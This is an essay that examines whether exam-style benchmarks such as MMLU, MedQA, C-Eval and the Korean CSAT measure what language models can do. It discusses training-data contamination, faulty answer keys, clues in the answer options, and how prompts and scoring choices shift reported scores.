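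The gap between the models' own answers and their users' answers is much harder to dismiss. Patients expect a licensed doctor to ask about missing symptoms, so the gap matters even if the licensing questions correctly measured the models' medical knowledge and the failure was one of communication. Medical schools teach doctors to ask, so a licence is evidence of this skill even if the written paper never tests it. A model can pass the same paper without having learned the skill. The models in the study date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking questions.

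Other studies test models on clinical material without involving patients. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025), Alaa and colleagues compared MedQA scores with performance on real clinical notes. GPT-4 had the highest MedQA score, but Llama 3 did better on the notes. They took this as evidence against the benchmark, since the rankings should match if MedQA measures usable medical knowledge. However, GPT-4 often gave no answer on the notes, so its lower score may partly reflect refusals.

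*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 100 real cases in which a general doctor had written to a specialist for advice, along with 1,000 variations. Specialists rated thousands of possible actions by how much they would help or harm the patient. In a later version covering models from 2026, following a model's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Most of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than following even the worst model's advice. General medical knowledge tests would barely distinguish many of these models, while the risk of severe harm varied more than eightfold.

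In a randomised trial in the same study, 101 American doctors each wrote treatment plans for six cases, two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 available and two with any tools they liked. Their plans were better when they could use AI, but still worse than those of the best models alone, partly because the doctors left out good suggestions. Members of the public in the British study got no such benefit, but they had older models, less medical training and a different task, so the two trials can't show which of these made the difference.

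### Predicting performance without the human inference

Researchers who use examination benchmarks can accept much of this and still defend them. To compare models, a score only has to predict how well they do at other tasks, whether or not it means the same thing in a model as in a person. Doctors can similarly use a patient's grip strength to help predict recovery from surgery, even though recovery doesn't involve gripping. Whether examination scores predict how well models do at other tasks is an empirical question.

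A model's examination scores probably have some connection to its other work, since better pretraining should improve both, and models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. But most other benchmarks are also artificial tests, so agreement among them can't establish that any of them predicts performance in a hospital or law office. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025), which proposes standards for medical benchmarks, includes a criterion on whether scores are linked to clinical performance. A benchmark earns the full two points if its developers have at least preliminary evidence of a link, such as a small clinical trial, and one point if they offer only a theoretical discussion.

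A score might predict which of two models is better without showing that either is good enough to use. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports that ten models scored between 0.975 and 0.997 out of 1 on knowledge of medical guidelines, but only between 0.182 and 0.447 on scenarios based on real laboratory results. They averaged 0.770 at identifying the relevant clinical information, but only 0.160 at formulating recommendations. Near-perfect knowledge of the guidelines didn't mean that a model could apply them to a patient, at least by this benchmark's strict marking, which requires models to match their advice to the evidence.

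The models' rankings also changed between the two levels, but this is weak evidence on whether knowledge scores can predict anything. All ten models scored within about two points of each other out of 100 on guideline knowledge, so small errors could easily change their order. A fairer test would also include much weaker models. A model that gets half the guideline questions wrong would probably give worse advice too, and a study of many models could measure how strong that relationship is and whether it holds among the best ones.

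If models' examination scores correlated strongly with their performance in legal or medical work, that would justify using the scores to choose between models. It still wouldn't justify saying that a model at the 62nd percentile on the bar examination is a better lawyer than 62% of candidates, because that claim relies on the link between examination answers and other abilities in people. The correlation could also weaken over time. If developers trained their models on many examination questions, scores might rise without much improvement in legal or medical work, making a correlation measured on earlier models unreliable.

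## Do high scores show knowledge or remembered questions?

If developers train a model on many examination questions, some of those questions may also be in the benchmark. Researchers call this overlap contamination. It lets the model score points by recalling questions from its training data.

### How the questions get into training data

Examination questions are especially likely to end up in training data because so many people want copies of them. Students practise on past papers, and teachers post worked solutions. Huang and colleagues noted that questions from China's national examinations are widespread on the web, so a program that collects pages for pretraining may pick them up by accident.

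*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists other ways test questions can enter training data. A web crawler may copy the benchmark's own files, or a blog post may repeat a question with its solution. Fine-tuning datasets often contain similar questions, and some developers deliberately add test questions to raise their models' scores.

Developers also have a legitimate reason to train models on questions with answers, since this can improve their reasoning. OpenAI included problems from two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K, in GPT-4's training data. It used only the parts published for training, but its search still found about 1% of GSM8K's test questions in the data.

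*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy questions are more likely to appear word for word in training data than hard ones written by specialists. If so, contamination raises strong models' scores less than the number of contaminated questions suggests, because these models would have answered many of them correctly anyway.

### Three ways to have seen an answer

One MMLU question asks which disease doctors treat with the enzyme recombinant alpha-iduronidase. The options are Fabry disease, Gaucher disease, Hurler syndrome and Pompe disease, and the answer is Hurler syndrome. The training data might contain this exact question with its answer, or a reworded version in a revision guide. It might also contain a medical textbook that explains the treatment.

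Hendrycks and colleagues designed MMLU to reward learning from the textbook. Its questions on each subject are a small sample of those an examiner could ask. A model that has learned the subject can also answer many of the others. If a model has only memorized the answers to the test questions, it can't do this, and its score doesn't indicate how much of the subject it knows.

For simple facts, training on reworded questions is much like training on a textbook. A quiz question whose answer is "Hurler syndrome" teaches the same fact as the textbook, although a model trained on quizzes may know only the facts that examiners like to ask about. The difference matters more in mathematics, where a model may remember the solution to one problem and fail when the numbers change.

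### Searching the training data

The most direct check is to search the training data for the test questions. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the rules developers have used. For GPT-3, OpenAI looked for 13-word sequences that a question shared with the training data. For PaLM, Google counted a question as contaminated if at least 70% of the question's eight-word sequences appeared in the training data.

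OpenAI removed spaces and symbols from the exam questions and GPT-4's training data, then searched the data for three random 50-character pieces of each question. It flagged a question if any piece matched. It flagged none of the questions on the bar examination, 39% of those on the LSAT and 73% of those on the Advanced Placement exam in US history.

Leaving out the matching questions raised GPT-4's estimated LSAT score from 163 to 169. It had answered 64% of the 39 matching multiple-choice questions correctly and 84% of the other 61. Having seen a question before is very unlikely to make it harder to answer, so the matching questions were probably more difficult, or GPT-4 was unlucky on them. Such differences in difficulty or luck could also hide a benefit from remembering questions.

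OpenAI concluded that contamination had very little effect on its results, but its search of the training data only modestly supports this. The search covered questions and accompanying passages, not answers, so a match may only be a famous historical document quoted in an examination. Both essay tasks from the Graduate Record Examination were in the training data, yet GPT-4's essays were only about average.

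The search could also miss contaminated questions. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out on AI Snake Oil that it would not find a problem whose names and numbers had changed. They preferred methods that measure the similarity between two texts, but acknowledged that there is no objective threshold for too much similarity.

The results may depend heavily on the rule for what counts as a match. OpenAI checked 1,000 MMLU questions and found about 0.6% in GPT-4's training data, whereas Meta reported a figure of over 16% for Llama 2 (cited in *MMBench-Live*, 2026). The models had different training data, but Meta's rule also allowed small gaps within a match. Outside researchers usually can't settle the matter because companies keep their training data private.

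### Looking for signs of memory

Hendrycks and colleagues looked for indirect evidence that GPT-3 had memorised MMLU questions. A model assigns a high probability to text it has memorised. If GPT-3 had memorised questions together with their answers, it should have done best on the questions whose wording it gave the highest probability.

"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" compared GPT-3's accuracy in each of 57 subjects with the average predictability of that subject's questions. The correlation was −0.43 with no worked examples in the prompt and −0.56 with a few, so accuracy tended to be lower in subjects with more predictable questions. The paper took this to suggest that GPT-3 had not memorised the exact questions.

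This is weak evidence because the check compared subjects rather than individual questions. Mathematics questions, for example, may use stock phrases and still be hard to solve, which would produce a negative correlation whether or not GPT-3 had memorised some of them. A few memorised questions would also barely change a subject's average. If GPT-3 would otherwise score 44% in a subject, memorising 5 out of 100 questions would raise its accuracy by less than 3 points. Comparing questions within the same subject would have been a better test. The check also covers only GPT-3, which OpenAI trained before MMLU was on the web.

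Another approach is to give a model a question without its options and ask it to supply them. Wrong options are particularly useful because medical knowledge isn't enough to work out which wrong answers an examiner chose. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) describes an experiment by Deng and colleagues in which some commercial models could guess wrong options the researchers had hidden.

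Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MMLU-CF*, tested whether 40 models could reproduce the original answer options for 1,000 MMLU questions. About 10% of the models produced text matching 1% to 5% of the options, and the rest matched less than 1%.

Even an exact match can be misleading. Zhao and colleagues illustrate contamination with the enzyme question, for which some models reproduced all four diseases in order. But all four are inherited disorders that doctors treat with replacement enzymes, and the list is alphabetical, so a well-informed guess could come close. A failed attempt is even weaker evidence that a model hasn't seen the question, since the model may remember the right answer without being able to recite the wrong ones.

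A model that had memorised the options and answers might also choose correctly without seeing the question. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models on Discipline Knowledge Acquisition*, using a bank of 20,477 Chinese examination questions. Without the questions, six models scored between 24% and 31%, close to chance, in every subject group and at every school level.

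### Rewording the questions

If a model knows a subject, rewording a question should make little difference. But when Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 reword the Chinese questions, accuracy often fell by 10 points or more. Baichuan2-7B's accuracy in the social sciences dropped from 60% to 34%. Shuffling the answer options had a much smaller effect.

These drops are hard to interpret because GPT-4 may have made some questions harder or less clear. The earliest model tested, released before the question bank, might have served as a comparison, but it already scored close to chance.

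Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, found a better way to interpret such drops by using existing results from small Llama 2 models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. After correcting for the difficulty of the reworded questions, they found that the original wording raised these models' scores by an average of 18.7 points. The correction mattered a lot on one common-sense test, where even uncontaminated models scored about 21 points lower on the reworded version.

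Xiao and Cheng then compared 47 public models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, on 3,691 questions from MMLU and three other benchmarks. The rankings on original and reworded questions had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. On MMLU, only Qwen1.5-72B-Chat and Yi-34B stood out. Each model's advantage on the original questions over the reworded ones was about 3.5 points larger than the typical model's, and its advantage over newly written questions was 5 to 7 points larger.

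This is good evidence that contamination rarely determined which of these models ranked higher. Despite the paper's title, it doesn't show how much contamination raised their scores. Xiao and Cheng measured each public model against the median of the 47, so if all of them had memorised the same tenth of MMLU, the comparison would not have revealed it. A developer could also evade the test by training a model on reworded questions.

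### Comparing old and new questions

Questions written after a model's training ended can't have been in its training data. Horace He found that GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021, solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 on Codeforces, a programming competition site, but none of ten recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor then tested it on problems from different times in 2021. It regularly solved easy ones from before 5 September but none from after 12 September.

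This is strong evidence of memorisation, because easy problems are unlikely to have become much harder within a week. GPT-4 also produced a link to the contest a problem came from when given only the problem's title. But the result may not apply to examinations. A remembered program can solve a whole programming problem, whereas guessing alone earns some marks on multiple-choice questions. Narayanan and Kapoor knew of no clean way to separate OpenAI's examination questions by date.

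*Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) compares GPT-4's scores on new and older questions from *JEEBench*, a set taken from the entrance examination for the Indian Institutes of Technology. GPT-4 scored 33.8% on the new 2023 exam and 39.6% on older ones. Some of the older exams were easier, so memory may explain only part of the 6-point gap.

Comparing models released before and after a benchmark is a less reliable way to detect contamination. Xiao and Cheng tried this with 69 models, but the earlier ones were mostly weak, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of contamination from differences in ability. On GSM8K, the estimated effect was positive or negative depending on how they averaged the results.

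### Making questions harder to memorise

Huang and colleagues took several precautions against memorization when they built C-Eval. They used mock examinations and papers from individual schools and universities. Most of the material came from PDF and Word files, which they had to convert and check by hand. They also licensed about 2,000 questions, around 14% of the total, that were not freely available.

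The answers to C-Eval's 12,342 test questions are private, so developers have to submit a model's answers to a website for marking. This prevents models from learning the answers from C-Eval itself, but most of the original exam papers remain online, possibly with answers.

MMLU-CF was a more thorough attempt. Zhao and colleagues at Microsoft extracted 2.7 million multiple-choice questions from web pages and selected 20,000. They published half and kept the other half private as the test. They used GPT-4o to reword the questions, shuffled the options, and in about half the questions replaced one option with "None of the other choices", which was sometimes the correct answer.

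| Model | MMLU | MMLU-CF | Change in points | Rank among 50 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 92.3% | 80.3% | −12.0 | 1st on both |
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 73.4% | −14.6 | 4th on both |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 86.3% | 68.8% | −17.5 | 7th to 11th |
| Qwen2-72B | 82.3% | 63.7% | −18.6 | 13th to 20th |
| Gemma 2-27B | 75.2% | 63.9% | −11.3 | 25th to 19th |
| Gemma 2-9B | 71.3% | 53.7% | −17.6 | 29th to 36th |

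The top five models kept their places, and the two rankings have a correlation of about 0.98, although Zhao and colleagues described the changes in rank as considerable. Some of the changes may have other causes. For example, the MMLU figures for the Qwen2.5 models came from a corrected version of the test.

Most of the drop in scores probably isn't due to contamination either. GPT-4o scored 79.8% on the new questions before any rewriting, 8.2 points below its MMLU score, but Zhao and colleagues had deliberately chosen harder questions than MMLU's. Rewording and shuffling lowered the score by another 1.9 points, and including "None of the other choices" as an answer option lowered it by 4.5 more. The researchers acknowledged that this last change makes the questions harder.

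A more useful comparison is how much rewording the questions and shuffling the answer options lowered scores on each test. GPT-4o lost 3.0 points on MMLU and 1.9 on the new questions, a difference of 1.1 points. The difference was 1.6 points for GPT-3.5 and 0.9 for Llama 3.1-8B. If the models had not seen the new questions, remembering wording and option order raised their MMLU scores by only one or two points. The gain could be up to about four points if they had seen those questions too.

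### Sitting this year's examination

A new examination removes the problem of old questions if researchers test models before its questions enter any training data. South Korea's university-entrance examination is well suited to this because its writers spend about 40 days in isolation before the test. For *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam*, Pyeon, Heo and colleagues (2025) copied all 46 mathematics questions within two hours of their release on 13 November 2025. They tested 24 models that had come out before the examination.

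With the questions in Korean and no images, GPT-5 Codex scored 100%, Grok 4 scored 97.8% (45 correct answers) and GPT-5 scored 95.7% (44). OpenAI's small open model, gpt-oss-20B, matched GPT-5, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 21.7%. Thirteen questions required a numerical answer instead of a multiple-choice one, so the best models can't have relied on guessing.

The leading models did not need to remember these questions to answer them, but they may still have learned from similar problems, as Korean students do when they practise on past exams. The paper's claim that the training data could not have contained similar problems is therefore too strong.

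China's Gaokao is a broader test. In June 2026, the Guangzhou newspaper Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报) gave the new papers to eight models and reported the results in *广东高考放榜，大模型“高考全科”测评* (2026). Two experienced teachers marked the essays and other long answers without knowing which model had written them.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and iFlytek's Spark X2 shared first place in the physics track with 708 points out of 750. That score would put them among the top candidates whose results Guangdong does not publish. The highest essay mark was 57 out of 60. In mathematics, Spark X2 lost two of the 17 marks on a difficult final problem because it used university-level notation.

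The Gaokao test was less carefully controlled than the Korean one. The newspaper assembled the questions from versions circulating online and used another province's geography paper because it couldn't get the complete Guangdong one. It also used the models' web versions and doesn't mention turning off web search, so some models might have been able to look up answers people had already posted.

### How much of a score is memory?

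For models from 2023 and 2024, remembered wording probably accounted for a few points of a typical MMLU score. GPT-4o's 88.0% might have been 85% or 87% without it. That estimate excludes answers a model had memorised so well that rewording the question made no difference. These tests can't distinguish such answers from ordinary knowledge of the subject.

Individual models could have gained much more. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), training a 7-billion-parameter model on the questions from six mathematics and science benchmarks raised its average score by 10.8 points. Memory also seems to explain why GPT-4 regularly succeeded on some easy programming problems and always failed on others.

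There is no equally good estimate for current models. Making one would require old and new papers of the same difficulty, and the Korean and Gaokao tests used only new ones. But the best models scored over 90% on these new papers, so their high scores on older examinations are unlikely to be mostly due to memory. In 2023, GPT-4 got fewer than half of the old Gaokao physics questions right, even though they had been online for years.

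When leading models score nearly the same on an old question bank, a difference of a few points still matters. A review of 55 studies, cited in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, found no detection method that works consistently across types of contamination and stages of training. A two-point lead on MMLU could therefore come from contamination that nobody can detect.

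## How wrong answer keys and the multiple-choice format affect scores

Some MMLU questions are faulty, so even a model that has never seen the test can lose marks it deserves. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 5,700 questions, 100 from each of the 57 subjects. The experts looked for each question's original source or, if they couldn't find it, for evidence in textbooks or on official websites. Gema and colleagues estimated from the results that 6.49% of the whole test is faulty.

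In Virology, 57 of the 100 questions were faulty. Nine subjects, including Philosophy and High School Geography, had no faulty questions. Professional Law contributes most to the total because it is by far the largest subject, with 1,534 questions. The experts found 18 faulty questions in their sample of 100, which suggests about 276 in the whole subject, out of roughly 910 faulty questions in the whole test. Sampling error makes the overall estimate of 6.49% uncertain by about one percentage point either way.

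### Five kinds of error

| Error | Example | Estimated share of MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | A Logical Fallacies item argues that spoiled things are inedible and Timothy is spoiled, so Timothy is inedible. The instruction to name the fallacy is missing. | 2.47% |
| Unclear options | An Astronomy option shows 10¹⁶ as 1016. | 0.44% |
| No correct answer | A College Chemistry question had five options in the original, and the one missing from MMLU is the right one. | 0.62% |
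| More than one correct answer | A Formal Logic key accepts "(F and L) and not C" but rejects "F and L and not C", which means the same. | 1.54% |
| Wrong answer key | The key is wrong on an easy Virology question about what a pandemic is. | 1.42% |

Someone probably introduced many of these errors when copying the questions from a website or textbook. Others, including those in Formal Logic, were already in the source. The experts' agreement on whether a question was faulty ranged from 0.64 in Human Sexuality to 1.0 in Formal Logic, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

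Gema and colleagues also tried to find the errors automatically. Given relevant passages from Wikipedia, Claude 3 Opus caught about 83% of the faulty questions, but its results imply that most of the questions it flagged were fine. Newer models may do better. Faulty answers have also turned up in much more recent question banks, including Humanity's Last Exam.

### What would a perfect test-taker score?

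Someone who knew everything MMLU asks about would get the sound questions right, which make up 93.51% of the test, and lose every mark where the key is wrong. If no option is correct, they could only guess, and would match the key a quarter of the time on average. If two options are correct, they would pick the one in the key about half the time. Together, these two types of question would add about 0.9 points to their score.

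The effect of unclear questions and options is harder to predict. They add 0.7 points if the test-taker has to guess and 2.9 points if the test-taker always works out what the examiner meant. The expected total is therefore between about 95% and 97%.

OpenAI's o1 scored 92.3% on MMLU, three to five points below this practical maximum and almost eight below a perfect score. Errors in the test may account for between about a third and three-fifths of the marks it lost. A score of 99% would be suspicious, because the model would have to give the key's answer on many questions where the key is wrong.

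Faulty questions don't explain every plateau, however. In *MMLU-Pro*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) noted that GPT-4 had scored 86.4% on MMLU in March 2023 and that most leading models were still at 86% or 87% more than a year later. They listed faulty questions as one possible reason. But if faulty questions limit scores to 95%, they don't explain why models stayed near 87%, and o1 later scored well above 87%.

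In Professional Law and Formal Logic, some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggested that these models might have memorised the questions, since knowing the subject shouldn't help a model match a wrong key. That reasoning doesn't apply to most of the faulty questions, because only 2 of the 18 in Professional Law and 1 of the 13 in Formal Logic had a wrong key. Most had more than one correct answer (11 in Professional Law and 9 in Formal Logic), and a model that knows the subject will often match the key on those. With so few questions, chance could also account for a difference of 10 points or more.

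### Do the errors change which model ranks higher?

Gema and colleagues reported that removing faulty questions changed the rankings in the subjects with the most errors. One of their main examples is GPT-4's result in Human Sexuality, which falls from 0.91 on all the questions to 0.43 on the correct ones. Faulty questions can't have caused this. The experts found only 17 of them among the 100 they checked. If GPT-4 got all 17 right and 43% of the other 83, its overall score would be

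0.17 + 0.83 × 0.43 = 0.53

If f is the share of faulty questions, a score of 0.91 would require f + 0.43(1 − f) = 0.91, so about 84% of the questions would have to be faulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score rises from 0.37 to 0.94, but the 0.37 is too low, because a model that gets 94% of the 83 sound questions right must score at least 0.78 overall.

The two sets of scores must therefore differ in something besides the questions. The scores on all questions come from Stanford's HELM, while the other set may come from a separate run or a different method of finding the answer in a model's reply. A filter that blocked questions about sex in only one run could also produce this gap.

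The ranks are not directly comparable either. Llama 3.1 405B ranked 16th in Virology among more than 50 models with the faulty questions included, and 1st among only ten without them. Within those ten, it moved from eighth place to a four-way tie for first. The sample contains only 43 sound Virology questions, and the ten models' scores of 0.86 to 0.93 correspond to between 37 and 40 right answers, a difference far too small to rank them. Removing the faulty questions raises Virology scores a great deal, but these results are weak evidence that it changes which model is better.

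### Clues in the answer options

Even when the answer key is correct, a model can get a multiple-choice question right for reasons other than knowledge. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone, without seeing the question. On questions it had not trained on, it scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is about 10%.

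Chandak and colleagues trained their model specifically to find clues in the options, so these scores show how much information the options contain rather than how much of it an ordinary model uses. Without that training, the same model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

Some success at answering without seeing the question may also be harmless. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, gives the example of a question with the options Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might take a shortcut and choose the soda can because it is the only drink. Or it might infer that the missing question is probably about recycling, which takes some knowledge of what people can recycle. To tell these apart, *BenchMarker* has models guess the question as well as the answer.

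Good question-writing can prevent models from working out the answer from the options alone. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of legal benchmarks, found that models could not do this with the four-option questions in LEXam, and attributed the result to how the options were written. In the Chinese examination bank that Liu and colleagues tested, models that were not shown the questions also scored close to chance.

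The order of the options can matter too. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* reports that models tended to avoid the first option, even when digits or Cyrillic letters replaced the usual labels. Suppose an unsure model never picks the first of four options and guesses among the other three. It is always wrong when the right answer comes first, and is right a third of the time otherwise. If the right answers are spread evenly over the four positions, it still averages 25%, the same as blind guessing. But shuffling the options will change which questions it gets right, and its score will rise if the right answer seldom comes first.

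On a multiple-choice question, a model can eliminate options it knows to be wrong or choose the one that looks most familiar. *None of the Others* (2025) replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", so choosing the most familiar option no longer worked. On questions from MMLU and a Spanish university-entrance examination, models lost between 10% and 92.5% of their accuracy. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost more than 85%, while a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 lost about 17% on the English MMLU questions.

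*None of the Others* treats a very large drop in score as a sign that a model matches questions to familiar answers instead of reasoning. That is plausible, but the altered question is also harder. A model that can give the right answer may choose the closest option when that answer isn't listed, especially since "none of the others" is seldom correct in ordinary tests.

### A reading test without the reading

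In AGIEval, Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-4 and ChatGPT the 206 English questions from the SAT, first with the passages the questions were about and then without them. With no worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 88.8% with the passages and 51.0% without them. ChatGPT scored 81.1% and 44.2%.

The passages raised GPT-4's score by almost 38 points, but even without them it scored twice the chance level. It may have picked options that sounded like typical right answers, or guessed the topic of a passage from the wording of a question. It may also have remembered the passage, or the question and its answer, because Zhong and colleagues had collected the SAT questions from public websites.

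Shortcuts and memory would both raise the score, so this comparison can't separate them. Testing on new passages and questions would help, because any score above chance would then have to come from clues or general knowledge.

The prompt also made a large difference. Without the passages, GPT-4 scored 63.6% when the prompt contained worked examples, but 25.2% when it had no examples and told the model to write out its reasoning before answering. The model may have detected the missing passage while reasoning and failed to choose an answer.

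### MMLU-Pro and its ten options

MMLU-Pro was designed to be harder than MMLU and to reduce guessing. Wang and colleagues gave the original MMLU questions to eight small models and dropped the 5,886 that more than four models answered correctly. They then added science and engineering problems from a website and two other benchmarks. GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra wrong options, and experts checked the results. The finished test has 12,032 questions, 83% of them with ten options.

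The experts found 350 wrong answers and 385 unusable questions among those taken from MMLU. Together these are about 5% of the original test, which is broadly consistent with Gema and colleagues' estimate, given that the experts never saw the easy questions. They also removed 1,953 correct options that the draft had marked as wrong. Adding options can therefore introduce new errors, and Gema and colleagues report that some of the original errors remained.

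| Model | MMLU, direct answer | MMLU, with reasoning | MMLU-Pro, direct answer | MMLU-Pro, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.2% | 88.7% | 53.5% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.7% | 86.5% | 48.4% | 63.7% |
| Phi-3-medium | 78.0% | 79.4% | 47.5% | 55.7% |
| Llama 3-8B | 66.6% | 62.7% | 31.5% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 66.0% | 62.4% | 27.0% | 33.7% |

The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo was about 2 points on MMLU and 9 on MMLU-Pro, so MMLU-Pro separated the best models of 2024 much better. Written reasoning also helped far more on MMLU-Pro, where it added 19 points to GPT-4o's score, compared with less than 2 on MMLU.

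Less guessing explains only a small part of the lower scores. If GPT-4o guessed blindly whenever it didn't know an answer, its 88.7% on MMLU means that it knew about 85% of the answers. With ten options instead of four, the same knowledge would give it about 86%, a loss of roughly 2 points, but it actually lost 16. For Gemma-7B, the same calculation explains about 7 of the 29 points lost. The rest comes from harder questions and more convincing wrong options. Wang and colleagues changed both at once, so we can't tell from their results how much each contributed.

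MMLU-Pro's ten options still contain clues to the correct answer. Chandak and colleagues trained a model to answer from the options alone, and after correction for guessing it scored 19% on MMLU and 34% on MMLU-Pro. They attribute the higher score on MMLU-Pro to options written by a language model, which may differ in style from those that people wrote.

### The same questions without options

Removing the answer options from a question also removes the clues they give, but the model's written answers then have to be marked. An early attempt was CG-Eval, a set of 11,000 Chinese questions in subjects including medicine, law and accounting. Zeng, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Generation Capabilities of Large Chinese Language Models*, objected that multiple-choice questions test comprehension and neglect a model's ability to write an answer. For questions that didn't involve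 calculation, they compared each reply with a reference answer, using a weighted average of four measures of similarity in wording and meaning.

GPT-4 scored highest, with 37.9 out of 100, and the weakest of the 19 models scored 25.5. These scores are hard to interpret because a reply that only added "not" to the reference answer would still share almost all its wording, and a correct answer in different words could score badly.

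Chandak and colleagues instead had a second language model compare each reply with the reference answer, as SimpleQA does. They tested this on hard problems from MATH, where a program can check the answers reliably. A matching model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 for agreement with the program, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Multiple-choice results for the same problems scored only 0.26. In 85% of the disagreements, the model being tested had chosen the right option but could not produce the answer without seeing the options.

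Multiple-choice options give models feedback on their answers. Chandak and colleagues noticed that models often solve a question first and then look for their result among the options. If it isn't there, they try again or examine the options one by one. Chatbot users usually don't supply a list that includes the right answer.

Many examination questions, such as those that ask which of several statements is true, make little sense without their options. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of the questions they examined from MMLU-Pro and the science test GPQA-Diamond, and those that remained were more often scientific or technical. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025), which also compared multiple-choice and open versions of the same questions, kept 7,130 of MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions after its first round of filtering. Open versions are therefore not quite the same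 test as the originals, because they contain only some of the original questions.

On the 126 remaining GPQA-Diamond questions, scores fell by more than 20% when the models answered without the options, and the best of the 17 scored 60%. Several of OpenAI's models moved up the rankings, while Gemma 3-27B and a version of Llama trained on R1's output fell considerably on MMLU-Pro. Chandak and colleagues suggest that the models that rose had been optimised for conversation.

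The drop was even larger in medicine. *From Small to Large* tested twelve models on 2,576 medical examination questions with and without options, and accuracy was 31.3 percentage points lower without them. All twelve models did significantly worse. The gap between small and large models was also wider without options. Part of the drop in accuracy may come from questions that are ambiguous without their options, but the drop is too large to safely treat a multiple-choice score as the share of medical questions a model can answer without options.

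### One test, several ways to run it

Developers also report different MMLU scores because they ran the test differently. Mai and Liang found that many companies didn't publish their full prompts and most didn't report using public testing software. The scores for GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 came from internal versions of the models that outsiders couldn't test.

In Mai and Liang's rerun of MMLU, all eight models available only through a company's service scored lower than their developers had reported, by an average of 3.1 points. Every model that scored higher than reported was one that anyone could download. These differences reversed some comparisons. Claude 2.1 led Qwen1.5-72B by a point in the developers' figures but trailed it by almost 4 in the rerun.

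The companies may have chosen prompts that suited their own models. But the rerun may also have put some of those models at a disadvantage, since Anthropic's system rejected the standard prompt for Claude 2.1 and Mai and Liang had to change the prompt's format. Changing the prompt alone can shift scores by this much. When Wang and colleagues tried 24 reasonable prompts, a model's MMLU score typically varied by 4 to 5 points, and in one case by 11. On MMLU-Pro, it typically varied by about 2 points.

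Scoring programs also differ in how they find the answer in a reply. Wang and colleagues' program looks for phrases such as "the answer is (B)" and picks an option at random if it finds none. Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of small models, describes a different program for MMLU-Pro, which first looks for a letter at the start of one of the last five lines. If a reply ends with the line "B) Hurler syndrome" and contains no phrase like "the answer is (B)", the second program records B, while the first picks at random.

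### When do these problems matter?

Some researchers think critics make too much of faulty questions, because nearly every large benchmark has some and they hardly matter while models' scores are far apart. The arithmetic mostly supports this view. If two models guess independently on all 910 or so faulty MMLU questions, luck will usually change the difference between their scores by less than 0.3 points. In 2020 the largest GPT-3 model led the next largest by 18 points, and no plausible number of wrong keys could have reversed that lead.

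Testing models with different prompts can distort a comparison more, but this too matters only when scores are close, as they are among the leading models. In the rerun, GPT-4 scored 4 points below its published score but still almost 40 points above GPT-3.

The defence is weaker for scores in single subjects, which researchers use to find a model's weaknesses. GPT-4 Turbo scored 60% in Virology, apparently one of its worst subjects, but 93% on the Virology questions that the experts considered sound.

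## Does one average score stand for general capability?

People use a model's average on an examination bank to support two different claims. One is that the average summarises how much the model knows across the subjects in the bank. The other is that it indicates how well the model does other kinds of task, such as writing software or translating a letter. The second claim goes much further, but even the first can fail, because very different models can have the same average. Here are two invented ones:

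| | Law | Medicine | Physics | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 85% | 55% | 50% | 70% |
| Model B | 50% | 55% | 85% | 90% | 70% |

A law firm should choose A and an engineering firm should choose B, but neither could tell this from the averages. If real models that are good at law are nearly always good at physics too, such profiles are rare and little information is lost by averaging. Researchers therefore study how scores on different tests vary together across many models.

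A model's rank on one benchmark correlates fairly strongly with its rank on others. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, compared how 17 benchmarks ranked models. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73. If scores follow a bell curve, a model that beats another on one benchmark will beat it on a second about three times in four. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types.

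### From many scores to one factor

In 1904 Charles Spearman observed a similar pattern in people. Those who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general intelligence was responsible. Researchers now look for a general factor in language models with the statistical methods that psychologists developed for people.

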